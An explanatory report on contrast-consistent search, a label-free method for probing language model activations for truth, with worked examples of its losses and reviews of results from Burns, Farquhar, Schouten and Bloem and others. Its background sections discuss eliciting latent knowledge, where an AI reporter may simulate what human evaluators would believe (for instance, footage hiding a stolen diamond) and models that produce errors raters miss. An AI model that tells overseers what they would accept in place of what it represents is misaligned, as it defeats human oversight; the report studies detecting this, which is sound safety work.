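# Contrast-consistent search and the objection that any feature can satisfy a consistency objective

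## Background: looking for truth inside a language model without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for answering yes-or-no questions from the internal computations of a language model, without regard to what the model writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS learns without labels, meaning that nobody supplies the correct answers, and relies instead on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the method's objective just as well as truth does, and gave examples in which CCS found a feature other than truth. Both papers use "knowledge" loosely. This report follows Farquhar and colleagues in using it to mean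 the information about the world that a model's weights encode.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. These numbers are the model's activations. Each list usually has thousands of entries, and a large model has dozens of layers. Chinchilla-70B, one of the models that Farquhar and colleagues studied, has 80, and they mostly read activations from layer 30. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, compares reading activations to decoding brain scans, except that researchers have perfect access to every artificial neuron.

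Single activations rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1 using the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and they are 2, −1 and 0.5 after the model reads "Cats are mammals". A probe with weights 0.8, 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.4 computes 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.0, which the sigmoid converts to about 0.73. For "Cats are reptiles", the activations might be −1, 0 and 1, giving a sum of −1.4 and an output of about 0.20. If we interpret the output as the probability that the statement is true, the probe classifies both statements correctly.

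The general form of the probe is p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) stands for the activations on text x, θ for the weights and b for the bias. Geometrically, the activations are a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the weighted sum θ·φ(x) measures how far along an axis the point lies. The weights θ define that axis, which is why people speak of a direction. A model has a "truth direction" if true statements tend to lie towards one end of some axis and false ones towards the other.

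Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures one layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image network, their probes' error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw picture to 0.31 at the last block of layers. The later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself does, but they rearrange that information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

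In the same paper, passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of a small, untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high probe score therefore shows that some information is available in a convenient form, but not whether the network has learned it or uses it. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that in language models, too, a probe may learn the task by itself and reveal little about what the activations encode.

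Linear probes trained with labels can separate simple true statements from false ones. Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model. Some of this accuracy carries over to subjects the probes weren't trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's published probes with a classifier that saw only the wording of each statement. When trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on translations between Spanish and English, the probes scored 0.97 and the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is about chance.

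Other transfers went badly. When the probe was trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, it scored 0.07 on a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on a 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.07 on a two-way question means that nearly every answer was wrong, as one would expect if the probe had learned "the first number is the bigger one", which is true of the true statements in the training set but of the false ones in the test set. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suspected that those probes had picked up features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

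### Where labels run out

Many probes can be trained on labelled examples. Google now runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on prompts already sorted into attacks and harmless requests. These probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. They lose accuracy when the inputs change, such as from short prompts to very long ones, but engineers can measure the loss by collecting labelled examples of the new kind.

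Truth is harder, because people can label only what they can check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. Even if every verdict in the training set is right, "label the code as correct when it is correct" and "label the code as the engineer would" both fit the data perfectly. The two rules give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, and those are the cases where people would want the system's help.

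Burns and colleagues at Berkeley saw the same problem in how developers train language models. A model trained to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters miss. In either case the model might still represent the right answer internally, since truth is useful for many tasks, so they looked for it in the activations. But a probe trained on people's labels depends on human judgment again.

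It is also unclear what the labels should record. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the system's own best guess, so a system can be honest and wrong. Human labels record people's best guess instead, and no data set lists what a model "believes". Truth may not be the right name for what models represent, either. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoded property as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, which would agree with the truth only where most of the text does.

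### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a research problem. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Footage can look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera. A predictor that gets the footage right in a case of theft must in some form have represented the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such information out of a model when people cannot check the answer.

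The natural first attempt is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. Developers would train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it carries over to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot tell apart:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
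- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on the easy cases, so they have the same training loss. When a fake is good enough, the translator answers that the diamond has gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator, because it reproduces them while training penalises the translator for answering correctly.

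A truth probe is a simple kind of reporter and has the same ambiguity. A model's activations might contain one direction for "this is true" and another for "people would call this true", and labels on easy questions are consistent with both.

Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about this problem. First, if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective simulates the evaluator. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that does not favour any one of several equally capable systems may still produce a simulator. The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that honesty is not guaranteed and does not estimate how often training would produce a simulator. It also applies only to feedback on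 behaviour, not to methods that examine activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying.

Burns and colleagues at Berkeley differ from Christiano and colleagues mainly in their approach. In the ELK report, Christiano's group looks for a method with no conceivable counterexample, while in the CCS paper, Burns's group treats the problem as an empirical one that researchers can make progress on with the models they have.

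### Weak-to-strong generalization

Later experiments imitate this problem by having one model supervise another. Researchers have a weak model label a set of questions, with some errors, and then train a much stronger model on those labels. They hope the strong model will answer from its own knowledge instead of copying the errors. When it is more accurate than the weak model, they call this weak-to-strong generalization.

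Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, first author on the CCS paper, had moved on to this problem there. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the supervisor's labels but would score 90% after training on correct ones, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4, trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, it recovered roughly a tenth.

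*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that it is surprising for the student to improve on its teacher at all, since the training explicitly rewards fitting the teacher's labels. Students did copy some errors, though larger students copied fewer. This last finding is less reassuring for future systems, because they will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which would make the human simulator easy for them to learn. GPT-4 had not been trained to predict the output of small models.

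These experiments also give an estimate of how much a label-free test could help. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student often improved at first, then got worse as it began copying the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, as judged by the correct answers, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping at the moment the weak labels would have picked. But finding the best moment this way requires the correct answers, which nobody has in the situation the experiment imitates. A property that right answers must have and copied errors tend to lack could take their place. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI name consistency as one candidate, and list as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a model's error without labels.

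Scores have risen a lot since then. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people at Anthropic spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and recovered 0.23 of the gap, while a team of nine AI agents recovered 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, uses a CCS probe to help decide which weak labels to trust. I don't think these results remove the need for a label-free test, because of how the experiment was set up.

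The agents could submit predictions without limit to a server that scored them against the correct answers, so labels guided the search for a method even when no method was trained on them. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

### Zero-shot answers and the labelled ceiling

In experiments, unlike in the intended use, researchers have the correct answers and can compare the accuracy of a method such as CCS with that of alternatives. The usual baseline is the zero-shot answer, which is the answer the model gives the higher probability when asked the question directly, with no worked examples. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues at Berkeley also calibrated the results by shifting the threshold until half the predictions fell on each side. This suits their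 data sets, which they had balanced so that each answer was correct half the time. Averaged over five models and ten data sets, zero-shot accuracy was 62.8% before calibration and 67.2% after it.

Burns and colleagues treat logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe with labels, as a ceiling for CCS, which doesn't use labels. Logistic regression adjusts the weights so that the probe gives high probability to the correct answers in the training set. Trained on the activations for both possible answers to each question, it averaged 83.7% accuracy on questions it had not seen. An unsupervised method that scores well above 67.2%, the accuracy of the model's direct answers, has therefore found something in the activations that those answers leave out.

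The ceiling applies only to linear probes, and a model may contain information that a weighted sum can't extract. In the OpenAI experiments, probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% on a set of language tasks, while training the whole model on the same labels gave 82%. Farquhar and colleagues add a floor to the comparison by including an untrained probe with random weights.

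## How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on negation consistency, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Burns and colleagues at Berkeley chose this rule because they expected few features in the activations other than truth to satisfy it. CCS writes each question with both possible answers, runs the language model on each version, and fits a probe whose two outputs are confident and sum to one.

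### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is one question written out twice, once with each of two opposite answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes", written x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No", written x⁻. The plus sign marks the first answer, whether or not it is correct, so for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" the true text is x⁻. Answering a question then means deciding which of its two texts is true.

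The method can use any two answers as long as exactly one of them is right. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative, then ended one text with "positive" and the other with "negative". For a data set that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, they picked a wrong topic at random, listed it and the right topic in random order as choice 1 and choice 2, and ended one text with "choice 1" and the other with "choice 2". They used about nine different wordings per data set.

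The two texts in a pair differ only in their last few words, so many features have the same value on both. A probe for "this text is about animals" might output 0.9 on both versions of the cat question, which is inconsistent because the outputs sum to 1.8 rather than 1.

### Reading the activations

CCS takes the model's activations at the last token of each text. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations at tokens before the answer can't depend on it, so they are the same for both texts. Burns and colleagues used activations from the last layer by default.

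Some of their models, such as T5, have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For these models, they tried CCS on both parts and used whichever generally gave the lower loss, which they could measure without labels. When they used the encoder, they had to include the proposed answer in its input, because otherwise the two texts would have produced identical activations.

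CCS can succeed only if a probe trained with labels on the same activations would also succeed. Burns and colleagues note that the model must therefore be able to judge whether the text is true, and must do so while reading it. They say it is unclear when both conditions hold.

### Subtracting the group means

One text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The first difference is a problem because a probe can satisfy negation consistency perfectly by detecting only the final word. Such a probe outputs nearly 1 on every text ending in "Yes" and nearly 0 on every text ending in "No". Its outputs are confident and sum to one, but it answers "yes" to every question.

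Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately. They compute the mean activations μ⁺ over all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same with the mean μ⁻ of the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 6 if the text ends in "Yes" and 2 if it ends in "No", and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

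| Text | Activations | After subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (6, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

The group means are (6, 0) and (2, 0). Before the subtraction, a probe with weights 1 and 0 and a bias of −4 outputs 0.88 on both "Yes" texts and 0.12 on both "No" texts. After the subtraction, the first activation is zero for all four texts, so that probe gives the same output for all of them. A probe with weights 0 and 2 and no bias outputs 0.88 on the two true texts and 0.12 on the two false ones.

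Information about truth remains after the subtraction because truth depends on both the question and the answer. "Yes" makes a true text for some questions and a false one for others. Other properties that depend on both also remain, such as whether the answer agrees with an opinion quoted in the question.

The step also requires a mix of right answers. If the right answer to every question were "yes", all the "Yes" texts would be true and all the "No" texts false, and subtracting the means would remove truth along with the answer word. Burns and colleagues used balanced data sets, which avoid this problem, but they needed the labels to balance them.

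They also rescale the activations, but found that this mattered less. Farquhar and colleagues divide each activation by its standard deviation within the group.

### The consistency loss and the confidence loss

CCS fits a linear probe. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for its outputs on the two texts of a pair. The consistency loss measures how far they are from summing to one:

L_cons = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

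The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output:

L_conf = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

CCS adds the two losses, averages the sum over all contrast pairs, and looks for the weights and bias that minimize this average.

If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair of texts, the outputs sum to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total is 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25. If the probe outputs 0.4 on every text, the consistency loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the confidence loss is 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.20.

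Each loss has a useless solution when used alone. A probe with all its weights and its bias at zero outputs 0.5 on every text, which makes the consistency loss exactly zero. A probe with a very negative bias outputs almost 0 on every text, which makes the confidence loss almost zero while classifying both answers to every question as false. When the two losses are added, the first probe has a loss of 0.25 per pair and the second has a loss of about 1. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as a second logical rule, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false.

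The confidence loss does more than prevent outputs of 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on film reviews averaged 87% with both losses, 81% with the confidence loss alone and 60% with the consistency loss alone.

The confidence loss seems to do more than keep the probe from outputting 0.5 everywhere. A probe without a bias can output 0.5 everywhere if its weights are all zero, or if they point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such a direction often exists when there are fewer training texts than activations. Schouten and Bloem blocked both solutions, and the consistency loss alone still reached only 58%.

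They attribute this to the variance of the activations. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the outputs can approach 0 or 1 only when the activations lie far out along the probe's direction. The confidence loss therefore favours directions along which the activations vary a lot.

To check this, they measured the cosine similarity between the learned directions and the top principal component, the direction of greatest variance. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average similarity of over 0.5, while probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no overlap even with the first few components together.

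This preference is useful because consistency is easy to satisfy where activations barely vary. Every output is then close to 0.5, so any two of them sum to about one. But the preference favors prominent features in general, and truth may not be the most prominent.

### The downward bias and its correction

The original confidence loss is low when one output is near 0, regardless of how close either output is to 1. Replacing each p with 1 − p turns the outputs (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8). The two pairs are equally inconsistent and equally decisive, but the total loss is 0.05 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

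The same bias appears when a probe outputs a constant k on every text. The loss is then (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1, which is lowest at k = 0.4, although nothing about truth makes 0.4 a better guess than 0.6. In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger (2023) uses the resulting loss of 0.20 as a baseline, because a probe with a higher loss fits the objective less well than one that ignores its input. Some trained CCS probes had a higher loss than this on new questions, even though their answers were still mostly right.

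Farquhar and colleagues corrected the bias by including the distance to 1:

L_conf(sym) = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

The best constants are now 0.4 and 0.6, which both give 0.20.

| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Original total | Total with symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
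| (0.1, 0.8) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Farquhar and colleagues used the symmetric version in all their experiments, and Schouten and Bloem adopted it. The correction makes little difference to a probe that is already confident and consistent, as the first row shows.

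### Fitting the probe

Burns and colleagues start with random weights and train the probe to lower the loss using AdamW, a standard optimiser. Each run lasts 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They do 10 runs from different random weights and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

Keeping the probe with the lowest loss requires no labels, but it doesn't select for accuracy. If some starting points lead to truth and others to a different feature, the rule keeps whichever probe has the lowest combined loss. Keeping only one run also hides how much the runs differ. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, reports that results vary a lot between runs, models and data sets, and that finding a good probe may take many attempts. On one data set in Schouten and Bloem's experiments, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.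 Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes in each setting and reported all of them to show how robust the method was.

AdamW normally applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Larger weights push the outputs towards 0 and 1, so training can often lower a probe's loss by making its outputs more extreme, without finding a better direction. Roger found that CCS probes were often badly overconfident on new questions even with the default decay, and that removing it made the loss on those questions much higher and the accuracy somewhat lower. Farquhar and colleagues set the decay to zero, so their probes differ from the original ones in both weight decay and the confidence loss.

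### From two outputs to one answer

After training, there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes": p⁺, and 1 − p⁻. They agree only if the outputs sum to exactly one, so CCS takes their average:

p̃(q) = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. The CCS answer is "yes" if the average is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting labelling of questions the induced classifier, to distinguish it from the probe, which scores single texts.

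Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, simplify this rule. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The sigmoid always increases and the bias is the same for both texts, so the condition becomes

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

The answer thus depends only on the difference between the two lists of activations. Within each pair, the true text only has to lie further along the direction than the false one, so a single boundary need not separate all true texts from all false ones.

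An induced classifier can therefore be accurate even when the probe's outputs make poor probabilities. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", the classifier gives the answer "yes", although both outputs mean "probably true". The answer is also "yes" for outputs of 0.45 and 0.40, although both mean "probably false".

Fry and colleagues found that the size of the outputs can be misleading in practice too. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, probes on the encoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, gave much more confident outputs than probes on its decoder, but they were right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probes. Fry and colleagues suggest no longer treating the outputs as probabilities. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still interprets them as the model's internal estimate of truth, which is hard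 to reconcile with these results.

### Which end of the direction is "true"

The procedure does not determine whether a high output means true or false. In the cat example, the probe with weights 0 and 2 outputs 0.88 on true texts and 0.12 on false ones. Changing the weights to 0 and −2 swaps these outputs. Both probes have a loss of about 0.014, but the first answers every question correctly and the second gets every one wrong. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) points out that which probe training produces depends on the random starting weights. The original confidence loss can favour one slightly when the outputs don't sum to one, but only because of its bias towards 0.

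In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy of both labellings on the test set and report the higher one. A probe that agrees with 30% of the correct answers therefore scores 70%. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. Roger notes that it uses one bit of information from the test labels to choose between the two labellings.

One bit can't turn a useless probe into a good one, but it does raise the score expected from guessing. Someone who answered 400 questions by tossing a coin would score about 52% on average under this rule. If the choice is made separately for each test set, a probe that gave high outputs to true texts about films and to false texts about companies would score well on both sets, although no single reading of its outputs would be right for both.

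*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) continues this practice. For its CCS baseline, it reports results from the better of the two labellings and the best layer, so it uses more than one bit of information from the labels.

Someone could choose the sign by labelling a few easy questions, and EleutherAI's later method uses labelled examples for this. The result is no longer fully unsupervised, but the labels are needed only to choose the sign.

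Burns and colleagues describe a way to avoid even this by using conjunctions. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "22 + 59 = 237" in group B, and nobody knows which group is the true one. If the groups correspond to truth values, exactly one of the two statements is true, so the compound "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false. If the probe puts the compound in group B, B is the false group and A is the true one. Replacing "and" with "or" provides a check, because that compound must be true and the probe should put it in group A.

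The argument assumes that the model works out whether a compound statement is true and that a direction found on simple statements also applies to compound ones. Burns and colleagues presented it only as possible in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023).

A forum post, *CCS on compound sentences*, tests how well probes trained on simple answers work on compound ones. On Llama 2 70B, the probes were 76% accurate on simple answers, 75% on pairs joined by "and", and 64% on pairs joined by "or", where untrained random probes scored 56%. Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern. The post suggests that the probes did worse on "or" because "A or B" may or may not allow both to be true.

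At that level of accuracy, one compound sentence would be weak evidence about the sign. But the method only needs to choose the sign once for the whole data set, so it could take a majority vote over many conjunctions. This would work if the probe's errors were mostly unrelated, but would fail if the direction reversed between simple and compound sentences. An accuracy score that takes the better labelling for each test set would not reveal such a reversal.

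Normalisation is also a problem for the vote if the set contains only "and" compounds built from opposite groups. These should all be false, so "no" is the right answer to every one, and subtracting the group means would remove truth along with the answer word. Adding an equal number of "or" compounds, which should all be true, would balance the answers without requiring labels.

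## First results, and which part of the method produces them

Burns and colleagues at Berkeley tested CCS on six language models and ten data sets in 2022. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the zero-shot answers and the supervised upper bound. Other researchers then asked how much of this accuracy comes from the consistency objective and how much from the contrast pairs.

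### Accuracy by model and data set

The data sets contain questions about the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, how a story ends, the content of a passage, and common sense. Most supplied 1,000 examples, 60% for training and 40% for testing. The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression |
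|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

T5 accounts for most of the improvement over zero-shot answers. CCS gained almost 13 points on T5 and an average of just under 2 points on the other four models included in the mean. It also had a small scoring advantage, because the test labels determined which end of its direction counted as "true". However, CCS depended less on the wording of the question, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers.

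CCS's accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Fry and colleagues ran CCS on the encoder of UnifiedQA, it scored 92% and 94% on two sets of reviews, but between 52% and 53% on reading questions, news topics and inference between sentences. Probes trained with labels on the same activations scored 89%, 95% and 71% on those three tasks, so a linear probe could extract answers that CCS missed. Schouten and Bloem found a similar split on Llama-2-7b, where CCS averaged 93% and 87% on the reviews but 59% on questions about cause and effect and 54% on inference.

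### Transfer between tasks

A probe that does well on one data set might have learned something peculiar to it, such as which answer is more often correct. To check this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each data set and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. In most cases it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the test task itself. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the data sets, slightly more than the 71.2% average for probes trained and tested on the same task. Burns and colleagues suggest that easy tasks make good training data because the activations for right and wrong answers differ more clearly.

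Burns and colleagues conclude that models may represent truth in a similar way across tasks and that CCS may approximately find this representation. Transfer across tasks makes it unlikely that CCS found a feature peculiar to one data set, but it can't distinguish truth from a feature that accompanies right answers on every task, such as "people would agree with this". The procedure also made transfer somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They normalised the activations separately for each data set, which requires a batch of unlabelled examples from the new task, and they chose the better of the two possible labellings for each test set, which would hide a reversal of the direction between tasks.

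### Misleading prefixes

CCS is meant for cases where a model's output is false but its activations contain the right answer. To imitate such a case, Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would continue the pattern and answer wrongly even when it represented the right answer.

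With the prefix, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The evidence from the other models was much weaker. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by 3 points, and DeBERTa's CCS accuracy fell by 3 points while its zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 1.

Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix of correct answers had similar effects. The prefix of incorrect answers may therefore have lowered accuracy because it was unusual text, and not because it led the model to imitate falsehoods. They also found that UnifiedQA's most likely words after a film review were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but that with it many were irrelevant, including numbers like those in the prefix. They take this as some evidence of imitation, though numerical answers to a question about a review suggest that the prefix confused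 the model more than it misled it.

With the prefix, CCS kept its accuracy on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from the decoder. This suggests that the prefix disturbed the later stages of the computation and left the earlier ones mostly intact.

Another experiment supports the claim that CCS can find information missing from the output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They placed the proposed answer in the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the last word should contain little information about that answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for an adapted zero-shot method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of these experiments involved a deliberately deceptive model.

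### Accuracy without the consistency loss

The same paper contains a simpler method, which Burns and colleagues call CRC-TPC, for contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component. It uses the same contrast pairs and subtracts the same group means, but has no consistency or confidence loss:

1. For each pair, subtract the activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text, giving φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻).
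2. Use PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most.
3. Answer "yes" if a pair's difference lies on one side of zero along that direction, and "no" if it lies on the other.

In the earlier example with two activations, the normalised texts about mammals were at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those about reptiles were at (0, −1) and (0, 1). The differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2). They vary only along the second activation, which represented truth, so PCA finds that direction.

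CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 points below CCS. A variant that looks for a direction separating the data into two clusters averaged 70.2%. Scott Emmons, whose analysis Farquhar and colleagues cite, pointed out in 2023 that such methods reach about 97–98% of the accuracy of CCS. He concluded that the contrast pairs, together with standard unsupervised learning, account for most of the performance, and that the consistency loss may matter little.

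The percentage makes the methods look slightly closer than they are, because guessing already gives 50%. CRC-TPC scored 20.1 points above guessing and CCS scored 21.2, so CRC-TPC achieved about 95% of CCS's improvement. This still supports Emmons's conclusion. Random probes applied to contrast pairs also do better than guessing, averaging 64% accuracy in Fry and colleagues' experiments.

The pairs matter because subtracting one text from the other cancels whatever they share, such as topic and style. The remaining difference depends mostly on how the answer fits the question, and for simple questions that is likely to depend largely on whether the answer is true. Burns and colleagues compare CRC-TPC with a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a gender direction in word representations from pairs such as "she" and "he". In both cases, the choice of pairs largely determines which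 feature the method finds.

PCA doesn't ignore consistency completely, however. Write a and b for the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along a direction. The variance that PCA maximises is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from the centre, much as the confidence loss requires. The covariance term adds to the total when a tends to be positive where b is negative, which is a loose form of negation consistency. PCA adds the terms together, so a very large spread can make up for poor consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit this breakdown of CRC-TPC to Belrose and colleagues.

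### Do CCS and PCA find the same thing?

Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If CCS is right 80% of the time, PCA is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of the questions. In every combination of model and data set tested, the methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect.

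This comparison is weak evidence, though, because both methods use the same activations and some questions are harder than others for any method. Their errors would probably overlap even if they worked on quite different principles. In a more direct comparison in the same paper, PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, generally matched or exceeded CCS across the layers of Chinchilla-70B on unmodified questions. At layer 30 they also varied less between random starts.

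The directions may still differ a lot. Fry and colleagues, who used different models from Farquhar and colleagues, found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between the CCS and PCA directions. The average was 0.78 between repeated CCS runs and 0.02 between CCS and random directions. Two directions can give similar answers without being close, because the activations have many dimensions and may barely vary along most of them.

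### Removing one loss term at a time

Schouten and Bloem tested the loss more directly by removing each term in turn. Film reviews, whose results appeared earlier, were one of five data sets. These are the average accuracies over 30 random starts, using activations at the answer word:

| Data set | Both terms | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
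| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the confidence loss lowered accuracy to between 60% and 70%. Removing the consistency loss changed accuracy by at most 3 points, except on film reviews, where it dropped by 6.

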